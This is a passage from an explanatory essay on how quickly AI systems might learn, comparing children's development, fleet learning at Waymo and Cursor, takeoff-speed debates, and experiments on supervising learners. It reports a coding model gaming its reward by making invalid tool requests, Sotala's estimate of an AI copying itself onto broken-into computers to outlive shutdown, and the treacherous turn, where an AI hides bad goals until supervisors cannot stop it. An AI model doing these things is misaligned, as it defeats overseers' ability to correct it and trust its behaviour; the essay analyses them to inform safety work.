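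This would explain why a five-year-old is small, but a computer doesn't have to grow a body, and its owner can buy more electricity. Other parts of a child's timetable also concern building the brain. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* reports that the brain reaches adult size at about six and that the coating of nerve fibres, which speeds up signals, stays rapid until ten. An artificial network usually has all its connections before training begins.

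The energy explanation is compatible with one based on learning. In Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), Kuzawa says that people have a great deal to learn and that this takes a complex, energy-hungry brain. Learning may be why children's brains use so much fuel, which may in turn slow their growth.

Anthropologists have tested the learning explanation by studying when people become good at finding food. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. The average hunter's skill peaked at 33, but it had already reached 89% of that peak by 18 and stayed at or above that level until after 56. The figure for 18 is less certain than it looks, because only 7% of the records came from people under 20.

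Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, analyzed data on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. By age 5, the average child brought in about 20% as much food as a 20-year-old, and by 10 about half as much. Children reached adult levels early for fruit, but were still improving at hunting and digging up tubers as they became adults. This pattern would be expected if difficult skills take longer to learn. But older children are also bigger and stronger, and the data can't separate the effects of learning from those of growth.

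Hunters in some societies keep improving after they stop getting stronger. Walker, Hill and colleagues, in *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of eastern Paraguay*, found that hunting ability peaked significantly later than strength. The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that kill rates among the Tsimane of Bolivia didn't peak until age 39. It gives a mixed answer on whether it takes 20 years to learn to hunt and gather. Children can make simple tools and hunt small animals by late childhood, but people learn the hardest skills around the end of childhood or as adults.

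Other results fit the learning explanation less well. *Let's Play at Digging* cites studies in which size and strength affected some kinds of foraging more than experience did. Pretelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hadza children in Tanzania who had spent time at boarding school gathered food no more slowly than those who hadn't. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) reviews newer evidence that people acquire many skills earlier, and produce more food as children, than the original learning theory assumed. Hadza children often collected more calories in a day than an adult needs.

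If learning does partly explain why human childhood is so long, a machine might also need a minimum amount of experience. But it might get that experience in fewer years, because hunters spend some of their years waiting for rare events. Suppose a hunter meets a certain animal twice a year and needs 20 meetings to learn its habits. One person would need ten years, but 1,000 learners hunting separately and pooling their experience would have 20 meetings in less than four days. Pooling would help much less if each lesson made sense only after the one before.

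The psychologist Alison Gopnik explains childhood as a time for exploration. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she compares it to simulated annealing, a search method that makes large random jumps at first and smaller changes later. She describes her two-year-old son with an avocado and a spoon. He banged the spoon, turned the avocado over and did whatever else he could think of, rather than trying to eat.

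Machines could do much of this early exploration in parallel, since 1,000 copies can each try a different odd thing with a spoon at the same time. Narrowing the search would still take a minimum number of rounds, as with the 100 options described earlier, but each round could be short, since trying something with a spoon takes only seconds.

### The order of learning

Children build new skills on old ones. In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*, an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2025), the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that people first become intelligent about simple things, then about more complex ones. AI systems have developed differently. Tenenbaum notes that some predict protein shapes better than biologists do, but don't know what a protein or a cell is. His colleague Jacob Andreas suggests that developers build language models backwards,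 because they train the models on intelligent adults' writing and skip the learning that children do before language.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, an older interview, expected the next challenges for neural networks to resemble the first stages of a child's development, such as identifying objects and forming goals. Language models instead learned to pass professional exams while still failing at some things that people find easy. A machine can therefore acquire some advanced skills without following a child's path. The order of learning may still matter, because skipping early lessons could leave gaps that make later ones harder.

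Experiments that change the order of training material have had mixed results. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts closer to a child's experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that arranging this material as a curriculum helped little. It also describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on abstract patterns generated by simple rules before giving it ordinary text. The model then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained without the patterns.

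A fairer comparison would give children and machines the same tests. Frank describes two such attempts, one on learning words and one on understanding other people. Researchers could run tests like these on checkpoints saved during a model's training and see whether the model passes them in the same order as children. If it did, some skills might depend on others, or some might only be harder for any learner. To find out which, researchers would have to train a model without the material for an early skill and see whether the later one still appeared.

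Children may also have sensitive periods, stages when a brain learns something more easily than it will later. A child could therefore have to learn some things by a certain age, but a machine wouldn't have the same deadline. Its developer controls how much each training step changes the weights, and can return to an early checkpoint if the model has missed something. A sensitive period that lasts several years in a child could correspond to a few hours of training, or have no equivalent in a machine.

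### From a childhood to a time limit

About 30 years of experience is enough for a learner as efficient as a person, but less might also be enough. Byrnes says that the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults, and that they didn't spend every minute of their lives learning as efficiently as possible. People also sleep for about a third of the time, so 30 years of life includes only about 20 years awake.

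Machines could need a minimum time to learn some of what children learn, because some skills depend on earlier skills and some lessons require waiting for physical processes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that becoming a competent engineer took 40 steps in sequence, and that each required building something and watching it for a week. Pooled learners would need 40 weeks, even if each copy had a person's sample efficiency and unlimited computing power. If an accurate simulation could run each test in an hour, they would need 40 hours. Nobody has counted the steps in a real childhood or measured how many of them a simulation could replace.

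## Deployed systems that pool experience

Some products already pool experience from thousands of vehicles or millions of user interactions. Their developers and regulators have published dates that show how long one copy's experience takes to change every copy. It took eight weeks in one well-documented case involving driverless cars, and it takes about five hours in a coding assistant.

### How a fleet of cars learns

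Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars record their driving, Waymo pools the recordings to train its models, and every car then receives the new software.

Waymo's cars observe the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025. If the cars averaged 30 miles an hour, watching all of that driving would take nearly 1,700 people working full time. Waymo instead uses a program called the Critic to search the driving logs for anything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Riders and local communities also report problems.

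Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the next steps. For each event that the Critic picks out, Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains the driving model on them. It then tests the updated model in a simulator, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. Waymo releases the new version only after a safety review. The largest models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

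The cars also have a form of shared memory. They carry detailed maps that Waymo keeps up to date, and the driving software uses these maps along with sensor data. Updating the map of a place can therefore affect how every car drives there, without retraining the software.

Most of the practice happens in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, at least 50 times the distance its cars have driven on roads without a human driver. Waymo still considers the road miles irreplaceable, because they reveal situations that simulators and human test drivers miss. The company has a commercial reason to say this, since few competitors have as many road miles. But if Waymo is right, even a learner with an excellent simulator would have to get part of its experience at the speed of real traffic.

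### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended the stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the fault to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had a feature that stops cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicts what others on the road will do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could move off. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles with this software had the defect, so a single update had given the whole fleet the same fault.

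| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the fix |
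| 17 November | Every affected vehicle has the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The last car got the fix 56 days after the first known event. Waymo spent the first 38 days finding the cause, writing new software and deciding to release it. Installation began six days later and took 12 days because Waymo updated the fleet in stages. Updating in stages limits the damage if the fix is itself faulty, but it leaves the old fault in the remaining cars for longer. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles during those eight weeks.

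Waymo knew of no collisions from this fault and linked 12 police citations to it, about one for every 1.3 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than a century to drive that far. Police don't catch every violation, so the fault must have been more common than this, but it would still have been hard to notice in a single car. Waymo's engineers identified it while analysing a rise in such events across the fleet.

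The correction also reached every car, and Waymo finished installing it before filing the recall. But cars kept passing school buses illegally. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district in Texas counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that can't explain later violations. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

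One of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November fix addressed cases where the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking a bus, so it could not prevent a remote worker's mistake.

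In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. That doesn't show the fix failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year had passed since. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer school holidays.

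Pickford, a school police official in Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A driver who gets a ticket can change the next day, but other drivers learn nothing from it. A ticket for one Waymo car doesn't affect how it drives until the company releases new software, which then changes every car.

Waymo can act much faster when it only has to keep its cars away from a danger. On 20 April 2026, one of its unoccupied cars came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By the end of that day, every affected vehicle had tighter weather restrictions and an updated map. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

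### Coding assistants that retrain on use

Cursor updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, much more often than Waymo updates its cars. Each update cycle takes five hours and uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. The cycle can be this short because users usually react within an hour of seeing an edit. As the model takes on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent, but also clearer because users will be judging finished work.

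Cursor reports modest gains. In a test that compared versions of the model on real users, edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor has not published a comparison with a model that learned from only one user's sessions, so these results don't measure how much pooling experience speeds up learning.

Retraining a model on user sessions can also teach every copy the same bad habit. At first, Cursor discarded sessions in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as the program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those sessions and treating them as failures.

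Cursor retrains another model, Tab, even more often. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports that each retraining cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests. Users give feedback almost at once by accepting or rejecting each suggestion. After one round of this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a larger share of them.

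| System | What changes in every copy | Time from experience to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab | Weights | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor's Composer | Weights | About 5 hours |
| Waymo after the flood | Operating limits and maps | Less than a day |
| Waymo's school-bus fix | Driving software | 56 days |

These times are not strictly comparable. Cursor's are for routine cycles, while Waymo's are for two particular faults, and Waymo's engineers can work on many faults at once. But cycle length matters a great deal when lessons build on one another. At the pace of the school-bus fix, there would be time for six or seven rounds of correction a year, compared with about 1,750 at Composer's pace.

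Mistakes are also more serious for Waymo than for the other company, because a collision with a child can't be undone, whereas a programmer can reject a bad edit. The school-bus dates therefore reflect how long Waymo needs to find, test and install a correction more than how fast a network could learn one. A pooled learner doing dangerous work might need similar precautions, even if its training took only minutes.

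### What notes can pass on

Most AI products pool less experience than this, and they do so without changing any weights. A chatbot such as Claude saves facts about a user in a separate database and looks them up later, which helps only that user. An agent that serves a whole team could use what one colleague has explained to help another. Agents can also write to each other directly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages during an incident described in a later section.

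Notes work well for anything a person or a model can put into words. Patel complains that a coding agent sometimes undoes an improvement the two of them had worked hard to find, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests writing the reason in the code, where the agent will see it before making changes. Any other copy of the agent that worked on the code would see it too.

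Patel's saxophone comparison concerns skills that nobody can fully explain in writing. The blogger replies that models have advantages the students in the example lack. They can read hundreds of thousands of words of instructions at once, and a teacher can send the same student back in exactly the same state as often as needed. They can also use programs, and he is confident that, with enough work, he could write one that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

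A shared program would let every copy play with its weights unchanged. But someone has to be able to write the program, and many skills, such as telling an immune cell from a similar dot on a slide, are hard to turn into explicit steps. Developers usually train a network for this kind of task.

Examples can teach a model some things that instructions can't. Patel finds that when he and a model write an essay together, its suggestions are poor at first and improve after he has rewritten a few paragraphs. The model picks up his style from the corrections, so he doesn't have to describe it. It loses what it learned when the session ends, and thezvi proposes saving the corrections and showing them to the model next time. A store of good examples could therefore teach other copies more than a list of rules would.

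The main limit is how much text a model can take in at once. Transformer reports that the largest models can take in one to two million tokens, roughly 25 novels at the upper end. Cursor trains on about a thousand times as much in a single cycle. A copy can search a larger store for the few notes it needs, but it can't learn a pattern that shows up only across millions of sessions unless another system has found the pattern and written it down.

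Pathways AI, a website that publishes essays on AI, argues that models will need to change their weights to learn important parts of many jobs. It cites research on tacit knowledge, the things experts know but can't easily explain, which even carefully structured interviews mostly fail to bring out. It describes agents that would update their weights every night from the day's work. One user's work might provide too little data for this, so it suggests that developers give everyone a learning agent and repeatedly merge the agents' weights. This is still only a proposal, and it is close to the splitting and merging that Byrnes imagined, applied to real jobs instead of books and sandcastles.

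Low-rank adaptation is a compromise between notes and full retraining. A developer freezes the original network and trains a small set of extra weights. According to Transformer, each set needs about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google already lets customers adjust its Gemini models this way. The method works for small changes but not for large new skills.

Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer notes. They can use the same notes with models from different developers, whereas they would have to pay to retrain each model separately. They are also reluctant to let their data leave the company, which would limit pooling between companies. Pathways AI says most large companies avoided Anthropic's Fable model because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days.

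### Continual learning by late 2026

By November 2026, developers had shown that a central learner could improve a product from its users' reactions several times a day, but not that the same method could teach a model a new profession. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor. Its model, Composer, started from an existing language model and learned much of its programming in simulated tasks. Cursor credited the large improvement in Composer 2.5 to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. Composer's five-hour cycle therefore shows how quickly users can help refine a skilled model, but it is little evidence of how quickly an unskilled one could learn.

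Some startups now sell similar retraining to other companies. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, which has 18 employees, recently raised 45 million dollars for a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's own work. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to analyze contracts and value businesses. The article gives no measurements of how much the models improve.

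Researchers have tested more radical designs on a small scale. Google's Titans keeps the main network frozen and attaches a small memory network, which changes its weights whenever the input is surprising. HOPE, another Google model, has some layers that learn quickly and others that change slowly to preserve what the model has already learned. It outperformed standard networks on several benchmarks, but its largest version has 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in real work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that this approach probably just makes a model forget a little less.

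The model that edited its own weights, described earlier, has not yet shown that it can build on what it learns. The Rio Times reports that every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't carry over. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. In a separate experiment at MIT, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model did not learn from its own experience, however, because Astra, a far more capable model, chose the change.

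Other projects are still plans. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method they have developed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that developers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The systems described here don't meet that standard yet, since each has either learned a narrow job or changed very little.

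The forecast *AI 2027* predicted that continual learning would arrive gradually. Developers would retrain a general model on data that included its work in real jobs, first every week and then every day. Cursor already retrains its model more than once a day, but all the copies do the same kind of work. A general model would have to combine lessons from accountants, nurses and engineers in one set of weights without losing what it had already learned. Feedback on the quality of some of its work would also take much longer than an hour to arrive.

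## Arguments about supervising a fast early learning phase

A general learner that started with very little knowledge would at first know less than its supervisors. Some writers see this early phase as the best chance to teach it how to behave. Others think the phase could end before anyone understood what was happening, or that good behaviour during it would prove little.

### Bringing up a machine

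In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

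Turing proposed teaching a machine like a child as a way to make it intelligent, not to keep it safe, but his proposal implies a kind of supervision. A teacher who puts in as much work as a child needs will see most of what the pupil learns and can correct mistakes as they appear. But if copies of the machine pooled what they learned from recordings and simulations while the teacher slept, most of the education would happen without the teacher. Turing also expected teachers to know very little about what was happening inside the machine, even if they could partly predict what it would do.

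The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted better ways to teach and test machines at this stage. Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, argued that it is hard to judge a machine's progress toward human-level intelligence, though not so hard to tell when it has reached it. Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, described environments in online virtual worlds, loosely modelled on preschools, with tasks for evaluating early-stage systems. A teacher there could see what a system knows and also how it behaves, such as whether it takes a toy that another pupil is using.

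Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, explain the difficulty with cognitive synergy, the idea that the parts of a mind depend on one another to work well. If they are right, a system with nine of the ten parts it needs might score little better than one with five, and its teachers wouldn't know how close it was to being finished.

A young system should also be easier to correct than a mature one, because it couldn't yet hide its faults well, talk its supervisors out of a decision, or copy itself to computers they don't control. Such copies would keep running after supervisors switched off the original. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a capable digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself on computers it broke into, if it was no better at breaking in than the best malware authors. He assumed that personal computers would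 be 100 times as powerful as they were then and that each copy would need 10¹³ operations a second.

### What a teacher can do with a machine but not with a child

Unlike a parent raising a child, developers can pause the learner's training, run it more slowly, copy the learner for inspection, or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Sotala describes how a digital mind could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, change each one slightly, test them over a long period and delete those that turned out badly. He presents this as a way for the mind to improve itself, but supervisors could also use it to test a correction on copies before applying it to the system in use.

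Copies also allow experiments that nobody could do with a child. Testers could put 1,000 copies of one checkpoint in 1,000 situations, each with a different opportunity to cheat. If one copy cheated, they could restore the checkpoint and rerun the situation with one detail changed, to find out what had led the copy to cheat. The restored copy wouldn't remember the first test, whereas a child who has been caught would probably be more careful next time.

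Testing 1,000 copies of an AI system would give less evidence than testing 1,000 different people, because all the copies have the same weights. If one copy can tell a test from a real situation, the others probably can too.

### How long people might have

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI. A slow one takes decades or centuries, so governments have time to pass laws and researchers to test safety methods. A moderate one takes months or years. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, which leaves almost no time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on what people have prepared in advance.

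Sotala uses the term "hard takeoff" for a case in which an AI becomes dominant before people have time to react properly, so whether a takeoff is hard depends partly on how quickly people can react. Three months might be enough for a company that had rehearsed its response, but not for a parliament that had to write a law. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly says that people designed institutions for much slower change, and predicts that, by default, there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

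Bostrom also gives a rough formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff can therefore be fast because a lot of effort goes into improving the system, perhaps from AI systems that do research, or because the system is easy to improve.

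### The case for a sudden change

Byrnes expects improvement to be easy. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that AI built on the brain-like algorithm from his article on the lifetime anchor eventually will. He thinks this algorithm must be fairly simple, because its design has to fit in the human genome. Humans also invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

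Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive version of this AI to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step, because its forecast is about language models.

He expects such a small gap because the two kinds of AI would improve in a different order. A language model becomes useful early by imitating what people have written, though he thinks this also limits how far it can go. A brain-like learner wouldn't imitate text and, like AlphaZero, would have to learn from scratch. For most of its development it would be worse than existing chatbots, so few people would notice it. By the time it could do important things that chatbots couldn't, its developers would already have solved nearly all the problems they needed to solve to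 reach superintelligence.

Byrnes puts the gap between unimpressive and superintelligent systems at two years at most in wall-clock time. It could be close to zero if a single training run covered that gap within a week. He expects training from a blank start to adult level to take perhaps a couple of weeks. If the system did 30 years of learning in two weeks, it would be learning about 780 times as fast as a person, and supervisors who went home for eight hours would return to find it had done more than eight months of learning. Byrnes says only that he assumes a speed-up of more than 100 times. At exactly 100 times, the run would take about 16 weeks, and the system would do about a month of learning in eight hours.

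There might also be no outside supervisors. Byrnes guesses that this AI could learn on a single graphics chip of the kind people buy for video games, although he expects researchers to use at least ten chips that are more powerful. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such an AI, and a government that monitored every large data centre wouldn't see most of these groups.

### Replies to Byrnes

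Ryan, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, expected the change to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of it taking about a decade. He argued that developers would first have weaker versions of the new AI, which they would run on huge clusters of computers or combine with language models, so the new method would partly continue existing trends. He expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research.

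Ryan also doubted that a simple algorithm would be quick to perfect. He wrote that one could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, but that researchers still needed many years to get this far.

Both men use Go as evidence. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become far better than any human. Ryan replies that Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. But he also cites a training run of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, which went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours. He warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. Someone supervising only that run would have had about a day of warning, though anyone who followed the research had years of warning that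 strong Go programs were coming.

Ryan measures the remaining distance in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's abilities vary. He puts a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above. He estimates that covering this distance at AlphaZero's rate of improvement takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in computing to add only 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best people. If that rate held throughout, covering all 5.5 standard deviations would take about 40,000 times as much computing, and developers might have to wait years for enough chips.

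Another commenter argued that because evolution works through small changes that are each useful, the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that each help a little. Researchers who had found only some of these parts would then have a partly capable AI and a lot of work left. A further reply was that engineers may add the parts in a different order. Inventors reached the modern steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in.

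Nobody can settle this while the algorithm is undiscovered. Ryan's point about scale seems strong, because companies already have far more computing power than Byrnes thinks his learner would need, and could use it to run an inefficient early version. However, the same computing power would let a company start thousands of copies as soon as a version worked well.

Byrnes has since changed part of his view. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), he says he was wrong to predict that language models would "plateau", because they may keep improving in some ways, as chess programs have. He still expects them to remain weaker than the brain in other ways, and he expects a more dangerous kind of AI to follow.

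In the comments on the interview, someone asked whether a million copies of a language model could each gather a week of experience and use it to train the next model. Byrnes doubted it because he thought the models would learn their own mistakes as facts and then make more mistakes as a result. Another commenter thought the copies might avoid this by checking their work through experiments or human review. A language model trained on pooled experience might therefore need regular contact with people to learn well, which would slow it down but also give its supervisors more to see.

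### The case for gradual change

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the general case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly less capable one, and people will already be using it. Byrnes quotes Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be an extraordinary change, but people would have lived with powerful AI for several years before the fastest part.

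Individual AI systems could learn quickly even if the economy changes gradually. For example, world output could take four years to double while individual systems learned new jobs over a weekend. Supervisors would still be better off than in Byrnes's scenario, because they could have practised on many weaker systems first.

Another reason to release AI in stages, which Sutskever gave in his 2025 interview with Patel, is that it lets people see AI as it develops. He said that reading an essay about what an AI will do is nothing like watching one do it, and compared this to how hard it is to imagine being old and frail from a conversation about it. He also saw merit in going straight to superintelligence, because a company that sells products has to make difficult compromises to keep up with its competitors, but he had come to think it more important for people to see AI along the way.

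He predicted that AI companies would become much more cautious once AI felt powerful to the people building it, and that fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety. He also expected governments and the public to want to act. He said that even if his company went straight to superintelligence, it would release the result gradually.

Patel added that he couldn't think of anything engineers had made safe mostly by thinking about it. Planes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, largely because people used these things, noticed failures and fixed them. Waymo's handling of its school-bus fault partly fits this pattern.

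This approach works only if people notice the failures and survive them. It may also work less well for AI than for planes, because an AI system, unlike a plane, might behave better during an inspection than at other times.

### Does watching reveal what matters?

The length of a takeoff determines whether supervisors have time to react to what they see, but even with plenty of time, they could fail to see that something is wrong.

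A young AI system's weakness makes it easier to correct, but also gives a system with goals its developers wouldn't accept a reason to hide them. While it is weak, the developers could retrain it or shut it down, so the best way for it to achieve its goals later is to behave well now. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has this reason to behave well, and its behavior may change. Bostrom calls this possibility the treacherous turn.

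The value of a good record therefore depends on how often a system with bad goals would slip up. The odds can be updated like this:

odds of bad goals after testing = odds before × (chance of this record with bad goals / chance of this record with good goals)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers initially think a system is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that a system with good goals always passes their tests. If a system with bad goals fails one test in 100 on average, 300 passes in a row reduce the probability of bad goals from 50% to about 5%. If it fails only one in 10,000, the same 300 passes reduce the probability only to about 49%. If it never fails while it is weak, passing tests during that period doesn't change the probability.

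A learner can't deceive anyone in this way, though, until it has goals that go beyond the task in front of it and understands that people are watching and could change it. Before then, its behaviour is better evidence of what it has learned, and corrections may work as the teacher intends. This is probably the best reason for supervising the early phase closely. But if that phase corresponded to a child's first three years, a system that completed 30 years of learning in two weeks would pass through it in about a day and a half.

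A learner built on a language model might never go through such a stage while in use, because it would already have read a great deal about deception and AI safety. Its supervisors would have to look for the stage during the first part of training, when the model was still learning language.

Supervisors could also miss something important even if the system did not deceive them. Byrnes points out that a test of a continual learner shows only what it understands at the time, and that it may work out the rest later. He imagines asking a superintelligent system about cryptocurrency when its training included nothing on the subject. It might be unable to answer at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting it might understand the subject better than any expert. A test on the first day would have revealed no dangerous knowledge, so testers would also need to know how quickly the system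 could learn what it lacked.

An AI system might treat people well in every situation it has met, then gain new abilities and meet a situation its teachers never thought to cover. Byrnes (2025) is far more pessimistic, arguing in *Foom & Doom 2* that without a conceptual breakthrough, a brain-like AI would scheme against people and not care whether they lived or died. If he is right, more careful observation might reveal the problem sooner, but it wouldn't tell developers how to build a system without it.

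### What a pause can do

Pauses give supervisors time to examine each stage and react, even if the system learns extremely fast in between. If developers stopped the two-week run after every simulated year to test the system for a week, the learning would still take two weeks, but the 30 rounds of tests would add 30 weeks. The whole run would then last about seven months.

They would also finish 30 weeks after a competitor who started at the same time and didn't stop. Byrnes thinks developers could deliberately slow down only if one group was far ahead, kept its algorithm secret and was willing to use up its lead to work on safety. He expects this to gain months at best. In the more gradual world that Ryan and Christiano describe, developers could spread the testing over several generations of weaker systems, although they would still have competitors.

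A pause makes a system's goals easier to see only if researchers use the time to develop better ways to examine them. If the existing tests can't distinguish a system with good goals from one that hides bad ones, running them for a week is not much better than running them for an hour. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, is only 10% to 20% done. It proposes more than doubling the field's rate of growth and, if possible, also gaining more time. Pauses long enough for this work would probably have to last years instead of weeks.

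Someone also has to decide to pause. If supervisors wait for a warning sign, any delay in noticing it matters a great deal, because a system learning at 780 times human speed does more than a month of human-speed learning in an hour. Pausing on a fixed schedule avoids this delay, but developers would have to adopt the schedule before they had seen any danger and keep to it when the tests found nothing. The system in Byrnes's scenario would seem too unimpressive to be worth stopping, while the one in Bostrom's would be behaving well and might be making its owners money.

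Companies have paused training, mostly after something had visibly gone wrong, as a later section describes. They must then decide when to resume. If a system might be hiding its goals, only a test that it couldn't pass by pretending would give them good evidence that it was safe to do so.

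## Experiments on supervising a system while it learns

Researchers have measured human supervision mainly on game-playing programs and robots, which are much simpler than the general learners that Turing and Byrnes imagined. They recorded how many hours the supervisors spent and which mistakes the supervisors prevented or missed.

### Blocking disasters before they happen

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could learn by trial and error without ever making a disastrous error. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before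 it took effect. The program also received a penalty for attempting the catastrophic action.

The researchers then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker took over from the person for the next 12 to 24 hours, while the game ran at full speed.

Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but at that rate ten million frames would still contain about 1,000 deaths.

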